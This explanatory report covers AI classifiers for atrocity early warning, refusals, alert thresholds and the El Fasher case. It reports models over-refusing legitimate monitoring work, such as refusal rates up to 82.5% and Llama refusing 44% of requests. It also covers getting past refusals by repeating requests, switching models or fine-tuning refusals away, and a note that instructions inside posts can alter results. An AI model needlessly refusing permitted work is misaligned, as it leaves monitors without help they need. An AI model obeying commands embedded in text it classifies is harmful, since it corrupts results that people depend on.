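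A state can use a monitoring system to find its critics. Suppose an interior ministry obtains the classifier that a human rights group built to detect incitement against the Orrin. If the model classifies posts by reading a written definition, the ministry only has to replace the group's definition with its own, such as "posts by Orrin that insult the army". This danger is realistic because many governments already use vague incitement laws against minorities, as OHCHR's expert workshops found.

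Profiling can also produce a list of targets. A group trying to protect people might have a model extract every name, vehicle and hiding place mentioned in threatening posts. RTLM broadcast this kind of information, and men at roadblocks acted on it. A model that infers ethnicity from names could help an aid agency identify who is at risk, but a militia could use it to decide which houses to search.

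OpenAI warns in its principles for national security partnerships that AI can concentrate state power and reduce human judgment in consequential decisions. But both OpenAI and Anthropic can make exceptions for governments. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with government customers to fit their mission and legal powers. OpenAI's only example of an approved exception concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The verification programmes that Anthropic names are for cybersecurity and life sciences. A government ministry therefore has a clearer route to an exception than the people who monitor it.

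### Weighing the limits against missed warnings

The arguments for limits are much stronger for some tasks than for others, and they are strongest for writing new incitement. Monitors rarely need this, and native speakers can write the few test cases they do need.

The arguments for refusing are weakest when the user wants to classify, translate or summarise text they already have. Refusing to label a call to kill does not remove it, and someone who wants to spread it doesn't need a label. Refusing may also mean that a warning is missed. An abusive ministry could use the same classification to find its critics, but a refusal triggered by graphic language wouldn't stop it, because posts that criticise an army are often polite.

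Tracking individuals is the hardest case. Monitors need to know who is speaking, and a secret police force needs the same information about dissidents. A model that receives only a list of accounts usually cannot tell the two customers apart. The provider sometimes can, because it can find out who is asking and how they will use the results. This makes approval by a person more suitable than a general ban or a trained refusal. But it has a serious drawback for small local groups, which may have no lawyer and may not want to put their names and purpose on a form that a government could later obtain.

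Usage policies also restrict some users much more than others. A state can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider monitoring its use, so the policies mainly restrict people who need the strongest commercial models or who try to follow the rules. The policies still have some value because many police forces lack the staff to run their own systems well. The best arrangement would keep the ban on tracking dissidents and add human rights monitoring to the list of exemptions, with conditions on who may be monitored and who receives the results.

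### What a monitoring group can do

The easiest remedy is to describe the task fully and include the post itself rather than a link. The October 2025 Model Spec instructed OpenAI's models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, so the prompt should explain at the outset who is asking and why. It should also include the codebook and ask only for a label and a short reason. The post should be in quotation marks or a clearly marked block, partly because the Model Spec instructs models to ignore instructions in quoted text. Otherwise, a command in the post might change the result.

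A group should not, however, disguise its request by encoding posts, inventing a fictional setting or replacing "kill" with a harmless word. Both companies forbid customers from getting around their safeguards, and changing the words would also make the classification less reliable.

If a model refuses an honest request, the group can send the post to another model. In the Oversight Board's test, refusal rates for the same requests about Taiwan ranged from 0% to 82.5% across models. In El Touny's comparison, three of the four assistants produced summaries. Repeating a request to the same model also sometimes works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote a flyer against Japan's prime minister in three of five attempts. The group should record which model labelled each post, because two models may apply the codebook differently.

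#### Agree exceptions in advance

A group that tracks individual accounts should write to its provider before starting. OpenAI considers the partner's identity and commitments to comply, the proposed use and the safeguards. The request could limit tracking to officials, armed commanders and channels above a certain size. It should also state how long the group keeps the data, who can see it, and that a person reviews every result before anyone acts on it. OpenAI's approvals apply only to the named partner and use, so an international organisation that shares its system with local groups should name those groups too, if that is safe.

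Even with an agreement, the group needs a second provider or a model of its own that it has already tested. It should also know in advance how to appeal.

#### Use models built for moderation

Developers train policy-reading classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard to label violent or hateful text, which should make refusals rarer, but a group still needs to count them. The Oversight Board used CoPE, a policy-reading model from the company Zentropi, to check 13,524 replies for refusals. CoPE's decisions matched human judgments on 97% of 390 replies that the researchers had set aside for testing.

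#### Run an open-weight model

A group that runs a model on its own machines doesn't need a provider's account or face its filters, but the refusals trained into the model remain. Zhu and colleagues ran both Llama models on university servers to protect the interviews, and the models still refused 44% of requests on average.

Fine-tuning a model on labelled posts, including ones it has refused to label, may teach it to answer. The group should then test it on new posts, since it may stop refusing but still label poorly. Some open-weight models come with usage policies, so the group should also read the licence. Refusals offer little protection against a capable state or armed group, because others can remove them by fine-tuning too.

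#### Record refusals as missing data

When a model refuses to classify a post, the post is still unclassified, so its label should be "refused" and never "not incitement". Refusals take many forms. In the Oversight Board's test, some models politely discussed the topic without doing the task, and others wrote a limerick that contained no criticism. A group that asks for a label from a fixed list can catch most refusals automatically by treating any other reply as a non-answer.

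For each non-answer, the log should contain:

- the date, the exact model version and the prompt
- the full reply or error code
- the language of the post and the group it targets
- whether a second attempt or another model succeeded
- the label that a human reviewer finally gave it

Technical failures need a separate code from refusals. The Board lost 476 of its 14,000 requests to faults such as interrupted connections, and checked that these were not concentrated in particular kinds of request. A group that mixed the two might blame the model for a bad internet connection, or overlook a filter that returns an ordinary error message.

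Reviewers should read every refused post if they can, and otherwise start with those that mention a place, a date or a named person. Until they finish, the group can report recall as a range. In the worked example, recall is 0.61 if reviewers find none of the incitement among the refused posts and 0.81 if they find all of it. A wide range means the group doesn't yet know how well its system works.

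The log can also show whether the model refuses testimony from one community more often than from another. If it refuses testimony from Orrin witnesses twice as often as testimony from their neighbours, the records will understate what happened to the Orrin. Swapping the two communities' names in the same statements would show whether the name itself causes the difference. If it doesn't, the Orrin may have described worse events, and people should read their statements first.

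## Deciding when to raise an alert and whom to tell

A classifier often flags thousands of posts, which is more than anyone can act on. A monitoring group has to narrow these to a few cases, find out whether the danger is real, and write a warning for people who can respond. Simple methods can shorten the list sharply, but getting anyone to respond is much harder. In Sudan, analysts warned for more than two years that an armed group would take the city of El Fasher and massacre civilians there, but the warnings did not prevent the group from doing so in October 2025.

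### From a million posts to a short list

Suppose a group collects a million posts a week, of which 1,000 are incitement. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. It flags 900 inciting posts and 9,990 others, so its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. At one minute per post, a reviewer would need about 182 hours to read each week's flagged posts.

The table shows what three ways of narrowing the list would do, under assumptions explained below.

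| What people check | Number to check | Really incitement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged post | 10,890 posts | 900 | 8% |
| Posts that a second model also flags | 1,809 posts | 810 | 45% |
| Accounts with five or more flags | 103 accounts | 100 | 97% |
| Flagged posts from one district with a sudden rise | 307 posts | 108 | 35% |

The second model is slower and also receives account and event data. It keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. This reduces the reading to 30 hours but lowers overall recall to 81%. This reduction depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both models wrongly flag quotations and the second keeps 30% of the false flags, precision is only 21%.

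The example of grouping by account assumes that the million posts come from 20,000 accounts with 50 posts each, and that 100 of these accounts wrote all the incitement, ten posts each. If false flags occur at random, a harmless account has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of reaching five. The rule would then find nearly all of the 100 accounts and only about three harmless ones. Real results would be worse because false flags would concentrate on certain accounts, such as that of a journalist who quotes incitement every day. The rule also misses anyone who posts only once, such as a commander who gives a single order, so a flagged post that names a date and place should go to a reviewer whatever the account's history.

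Tracking change over time works even when most flags are false. Say the posts come equally from 50 districts. A typical district has 20 inciting posts a week and gets about 218 flags, 200 of them false. Chance alone would move that total by about 14 in an ordinary week. If incitement rises to 120 posts, the total jumps to 307, far outside the normal range, so reviewers know which district to check. An election or a football match could also cause a jump by increasing the number of posts, so the group should also compare the share of posts flagged.

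### When a missed case costs more than a false alarm

If missing a real attack does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). With *k* at 50, the threshold is about 2%. If the action would stop only one attack in ten, *k* effectively falls to 5 and the threshold rises to about 17%.

A group therefore needs a different threshold for each action. Phoning a contact in the market town takes ten minutes, so even a weak signal justifies it. Telling traders to stay at home costs them a day's income. Evacuating a town may send families down a road where gunmen are waiting, so it requires much stronger evidence.

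Repeated false alarms also lead recipients to stop paying attention. *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, 2021) summarises a seminar series at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum where participants discussed this problem. Since most countries on a risk list will have no mass killing, participants advised making the list no longer than officials can handle. They also suggested giving officials a record of the source's past accuracy and having "red teams" of colleagues try to prove a warning wrong before it goes out.

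Nobody seems to have measured how quickly false alarms erode trust in atrocity warnings. The best evidence is testimony to British MPs in June 2026, published as the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026). Nathaniel Raymond directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, which uses satellite images and public information to detect threats to civilians. He said that in 2024 the Foreign Office told his team to warn only once that El Fasher was falling, when they were sure. Kate Ferguson, co-director of the charity Protection Approaches, described being told, "Don't cry wolf."

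Requiring certainty before raising an alert spares officials false alarms, but certainty may come only when the attackers are already in the streets. It also sets a higher bar than the law does. Kennedy, a British lawyer and peer, points out in the 2026 article *Atrocities do not begin with killing* that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk.

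A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Baroness Chapman, the British minister for Africa, told the MPs that renewed conflict in and around Ethiopia had looked imminent in early 2026 but later seemed less likely. She had raised it with every Ethiopian minister she met, but said she could never claim to have prevented it. A track record should therefore include what people did after each warning as well as whether violence followed.

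### How a flag becomes a warning

Someone who reads the language should first check the original post, its thread and the account's history. They should also check posts that the model refused to label. The reviewer then needs to find out what is happening in the area, usually by asking people who live there.

The Sentinel Project, a non-profit that works on genocide prevention, has proposed a warning system built around people in and around the threatened area. *Localized Early Warning Systems*, a concept paper Langberg wrote for the project in 2013, models the system on flood warnings. Trained local volunteers would report signs of danger to an operations centre that other volunteers staff day and night. The centre would send one of three messages (alert, prepare or evacuate) by radio, text message, megaphone or coloured flag. People who receive the most urgent message would go to places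 chosen in advance and report back.

Langberg credits a flood warning system of this type in the Philippines with saving 200 lives in December 2011 and 158 two months later. His paper has no results for armed attacks. Unlike a flood, a militia can intercept a warning, wait at the evacuation point or send a false message, as RTLM did when it told Tutsi to come out of hiding. A local network therefore needs a way to verify who sent a message, and more than one meeting place.

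The network is mainly useful to an outside group for confirmation. The group should ask at least two people who don't rely on each other for information, preferably from different communities, and should ask an open question such as "What have you seen at the market?" If it asks whether the militia is coming, people may just repeat the rumour back to it.

The group then compares the answers with event data, remembering that an absence of records is weak evidence of safety. The final step is a written judgement. For the invented threat to the Orrin traders, it might read:

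> We think an attack on Orrin traders at Thursday's market is likely (60–80%). A commander with about 200 armed men has called his followers there, and his earlier "clean-ups" drove Orrin families out of two villages. Gunmen killed two traders nearby on Monday. Two contacts who do not know each other have seen armed men arriving, but a third has seen nothing unusual. We do not know whether the police will step in. Closing the market would remove the target. We will update this at 6 p.m.

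Stating probabilities as numbers prevents officials from mistaking "worst case" for "unlikely", which the seminar's participants say they tend to do however probable the outcome is. Some forecasting teams leave out margins of error because they fear that readers will dismiss the forecast. Håvard Hegre, a conflict researcher at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, suggests giving the chances of several outcomes. For example, a forecast could give a 95% chance of more than 100 deaths, a 50% chance of more than 500, and a 5% chance of more than 1,000. His essay appears in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022), a collection from the same seminar series.

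A language model can draft the note and link each statement to its source. People should set the probability, because models have done poorly at forecasting. A named person should approve the final text.

### Risks to monitors and to the people named

Publishing evidence can make its source useless for future warnings. Raymond's team used commercial data to follow phones belonging to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group besieging El Fasher. He said some of these phones travelled to Abu Dhabi, which suggested a direct link between the RSF and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). When British officials asked him to release the data in May 2024, he feared that the RSF would change its habits and his team would no longer be able to predict attacks. The team published evidence about weapons instead. It disclosed the phone tracking only in 2026, after the city had fallen.

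Local monitors face greater danger because the perpetrators can reach them. Victor Okorie, a Nigerian researcher who contributed to the essay collection, describes countries where institutions refuse permission for research that might embarrass the state, and where scholars fear punishment for what they publish. A group can at least keep contacts' names out of its main database and avoid asking anyone to take a photograph that only one person could have taken. The work can also cause psychological harm. Matthew Smith, who runs the human rights group Fortify Rights, told the MPs that he had suffered post-traumatic stress despite having doctors and family to help him, and that many people on the front line have neither.

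A warning can also endanger the people it describes, by naming the wrong person as an inciter or revealing where a minority is hiding. It is safest to write two versions. The public version gives the district and the type of threat. The private version adds names and exact locations, and goes only to people who need them to act.

### Who receives a warning

The UN Office on Genocide Prevention and the Responsibility to Protect alerts the Secretary-General first, then the Security Council, then the wider UN system, according to UN News' *Global atrocity risks rising, warns new UN adviser on genocide prevention*. Chaloka Beyani, who became the Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide in August 2025, said that his office was designed to "engage quietly" and makes public statements when necessary. The office leaves it to the courts to decide whether genocide has occurred.

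The threatened community is not on that list. Langberg objects that a warning sent this way could take months or years to reach the people in danger, if it reaches them at all. A group with urgent information should therefore contact several recipients at once and adapt the warning for each.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it most needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| UN genocide prevention office | Alert UN leaders, use quiet diplomacy | How the pattern fits its 14 risk factors |
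| Governments | Press the perpetrators' backers, freeze assets, review arms exports | Which actions are still possible, and by when |
| Platforms | Remove or limit posts, and preserve them as evidence | Links, translations and the local meaning |
| Threatened communities | Leave, hide or close a market | Place, time and a safe route |

Even within one government, it can be unclear who should decide. The Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes' *The Atrocity Crimes Review* (2026) examined how Britain handles these risks. Kennedy, who chairs the group behind it, writes that the system is opaque and inconsistently triggered. She calls for published criteria and a reliable route from embassies to senior ministers. Platforms may also fail to act, as Facebook did in Myanmar.

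Whether to go public is a separate choice. Some seminar participants preferred to share sensitive findings privately, partly because a government named as a possible perpetrator will attack the report. Others thought publicity could get a warning past officials who were blocking it.

### What happened in El Fasher

War broke out between Sudan's army and the RSF in April 2023. That summer the RSF killed large numbers of Masalit, a minority in West Darfur. Raymond (2026) told the MPs in *Written Testimony* that by July 2023 his lab expected an attack on El Fasher and the camps around it. As many as 1.5 million people were at risk, most of them from two other minorities, the Fur and the Zaghawa. The same month, he urged Security Council members to send peacekeepers from South Sudan before the dry season made the roads passable, though he admitted that they probably wouldn't.

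The siege began in spring 2024 and lasted more than 18 months. The lab published nearly 70 reports and privately briefed British officials more than two dozen times. On 26 September 2025, a month before the city fell, it gave a British diplomat at the UN the text of an urgent cable to send to London.

The UN human rights office concluded that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days after the RSF took the city. Raymond's lab thinks as many as 60,000 may have died in October and November, based partly on more than 150 piles in satellite images that look like clusters of bodies. This difference may never be resolved, because the RSF burned and buried many of the dead. UN investigators found that the violence bore "the hallmarks of genocide", according to the Sudan Core Group's *UN Fact Finding Mission report on El Fasher*.

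The lab's warnings were right about the place, the perpetrators and the victims, but less precise about timing. It judged an assault imminent in November 2023, almost two years before the city fell. An official who wanted to be told only once could have counted that as a false alarm. But the siege began within months, and a Security Council resolution seems to have delayed the assault. After the Council passed Resolution 2736 in June 2024, demanding an end to the siege, the lab saw RSF vehicles stop. Raymond said a confidential source reported that the UAE had told the RSF to hold its attack. Tens of thousands of people, perhaps more than 100,000, fled during the pause. The attack resumed once it was clear that nobody would enforce the resolution.

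This is the case's best evidence that acting on a warning could save lives, but the images show only that the vehicles halted. The explanation for why they halted comes from one anonymous source, and the UAE has repeatedly denied supporting the RSF.

#### Why Britain did not do more

Britain leads on Sudan in the Security Council. *UK aid to Sudan* (2025), a review by Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, found that the government chose not to pursue a more ambitious approach to protecting civilians, citing political obstacles and limited administrative resources. Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025) reports that officials had prepared four options and took the "least ambitious" because of budget limits.

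The witnesses disagreed about the cause. Raymond blamed ministers' reluctance to confront the UAE, an ally. Ferguson thought the choice of the weakest option had more to do with a culture of hesitation in the Foreign Office and the lack of any strategy for atrocities. Chapman doubted that publicly naming the UAE would have worked and said that about 12 countries were interfering in Sudan. She also said she did not believe ministers had ever rejected the most ambitious option put to them, but she became Africa minister only in September 2025, about a year after the decision Ferguson described. The government also notes in ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* that Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting Sudan's civilians that every other Security Council member supported.

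None of these explanations involves a failure of detection. The officials who asked Raymond to publish his phone data presumably believed it, but they wanted evidence they could cite in public.

#### The next city

By June 2026, El Obeid, another Sudanese city, was under threat. British officials told the MPs that this time early warning had led to specific instructions to embassies within days. The following month, UN investigators warned that the city "must not become the next crime scene", according to allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026). In UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026), a minister lists an urgent debate at the UN Human Rights Council in July, an inquiry into the siege, and a coalition of states that Britain co-founded in February to prevent atrocities in Sudan.

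The response was faster than the one to El Fasher, but it consisted mostly of statements and investigations. Chapman said such work often left her thinking, "But okay, so what?"

### Warning as persuasion

Chiara De Franco, a political scientist, studied seven conflicts that involved mass atrocities. In the essay collection from the museum's seminars, she argues that warning should be treated as an attempt to persuade particular people, not as a transfer of information. The warnings that worked were clear and specific, and explained why the danger mattered to the recipient's own interests. They usually came from people the recipient already knew and trusted, and they fitted with what officials were hearing from other sources. Very early warnings can fail because the recipient is busy with current crises.

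In the same collection, the psychologist Paul Slovic describes why people may do nothing even when they believe a warning:

- Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims and may even shrink as the number rises.
- People help less when they are reminded of others whom they cannot help.
- Officials facing a hard choice favour the aim that is easiest to defend, which is usually national security.

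Slovic advises telling the stories of individuals as well as giving totals. That might help with public opinion, but El Fasher suggests that persuasion has limits. Raymond's team was specific, had regular contact with officials and proposed concrete steps. If he is right about the UAE, the obstacle was the third item on Slovic's list, and better wording of the warnings would not have removed it.

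Ferguson and Raymond therefore want rules that force a decision. Ferguson proposed a duty for ministers to consider serious warnings, which Chapman thought could be good if used sparingly. Raymond pointed to reforms the United States made after the Rwandan genocide, including a formal atrocity alert inside the State Department, a channel for dissent outside the chain of command, and planning manuals for military responses. These rules ensure that somebody has to answer a warning, but they can't guarantee that anyone will decide to act on it.

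### American and UN capacity in 2025 and 2026

The institutions that check and act on warnings have shrunk. According to the seminar, when violence broke out in Burundi in 2015, the US government sent help to local groups faster because a risk assessment had already identified what to watch for. The assessment followed a framework written by the State Department and USAID, the American aid agency. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN Should Protect Its Long Underfunded Human Rights Pillar* (2025) reported that the administration had also halted most of its obligatory payments to the UN, while China was paying extremely late.

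The UN has less capacity to verify alerts just as software can produce more of them. Its revised budget for 2026 proposed cutting resources by 15.1% and posts by 18.8%, according to IISD's *UN revises 2026 programme budget estimates responds to UN80 Initiative*. The UN human rights office was $90 million short in 2025 and was cutting about 300 posts, according to the Associated Press' *UN human rights office in 'survival mode' with $90M budget shortfall* (2025). Swissinfo reported that the office carried out 5,000 monitoring missions in 2025, down from 11,000 the year before. These missions provide the on-the-ground checks that turn a flag into a credible warning.

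Some of the structure has survived political attacks. ISHR's *UN80 reform states endorse slashing of human rights budget* reports that member states voted 85 to 14 against removing funds from a set of human rights investigations, including the one on Sudan. They also rejected an attempt to delete all references to the UN's adviser on the Responsibility to Protect. The Sudan investigators' mandate was renewed in October 2026.

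### Is detection the bottleneck?

Supporters of AI in this field argue that it lets people monitor far more places and respond sooner. Quscondy Abdulshafi, who co-founded a student movement against the genocide in Darfur, writes in the seminar's essay collection that traditional methods can't cope with the volume of online speech. He proposes that the Holocaust Museum work with Facebook on urgent cases. Kennedy thinks AI may help spot sudden changes in hate speech, forced movement or attacks on infrastructure. She also warns that governments can use the same tools for surveillance, as does the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026).

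The opposing view is that the world usually knows about the danger already. Clionadh Raleigh, who founded ACLED, writes in the same collection that "we know where conflicts are now", and that this seems to make little difference to whether anyone responds. She thinks responders need detailed local knowledge, such as which roads will be passable, more than they need predictions of where violence will occur. Ferguson adds that officials in a crisis tend to ask for more evidence, especially when they already have plenty. More automated warnings could therefore give reluctant officials another reason to wait. Ferguson thinks the cheapest improvement is to trust the people closest to the danger.

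El Fasher strongly supports the sceptics, but it is an unusual case. A well-equipped laboratory watched the city for two years, mostly by satellite, so a language model that read posts could have added little. Most threatened towns have no such laboratory watching them. Dangers that nobody noticed are also less likely to lead to a parliamentary hearing, so the famous failures make detection look less important than it is.

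The value of faster detection also depends on who receives the result. A foreign ministry that has ignored 70 reports will probably ignore another. A family warned a day before a planned attack can leave without waiting for the Security Council to act, if the warning reaches them and a road is open.
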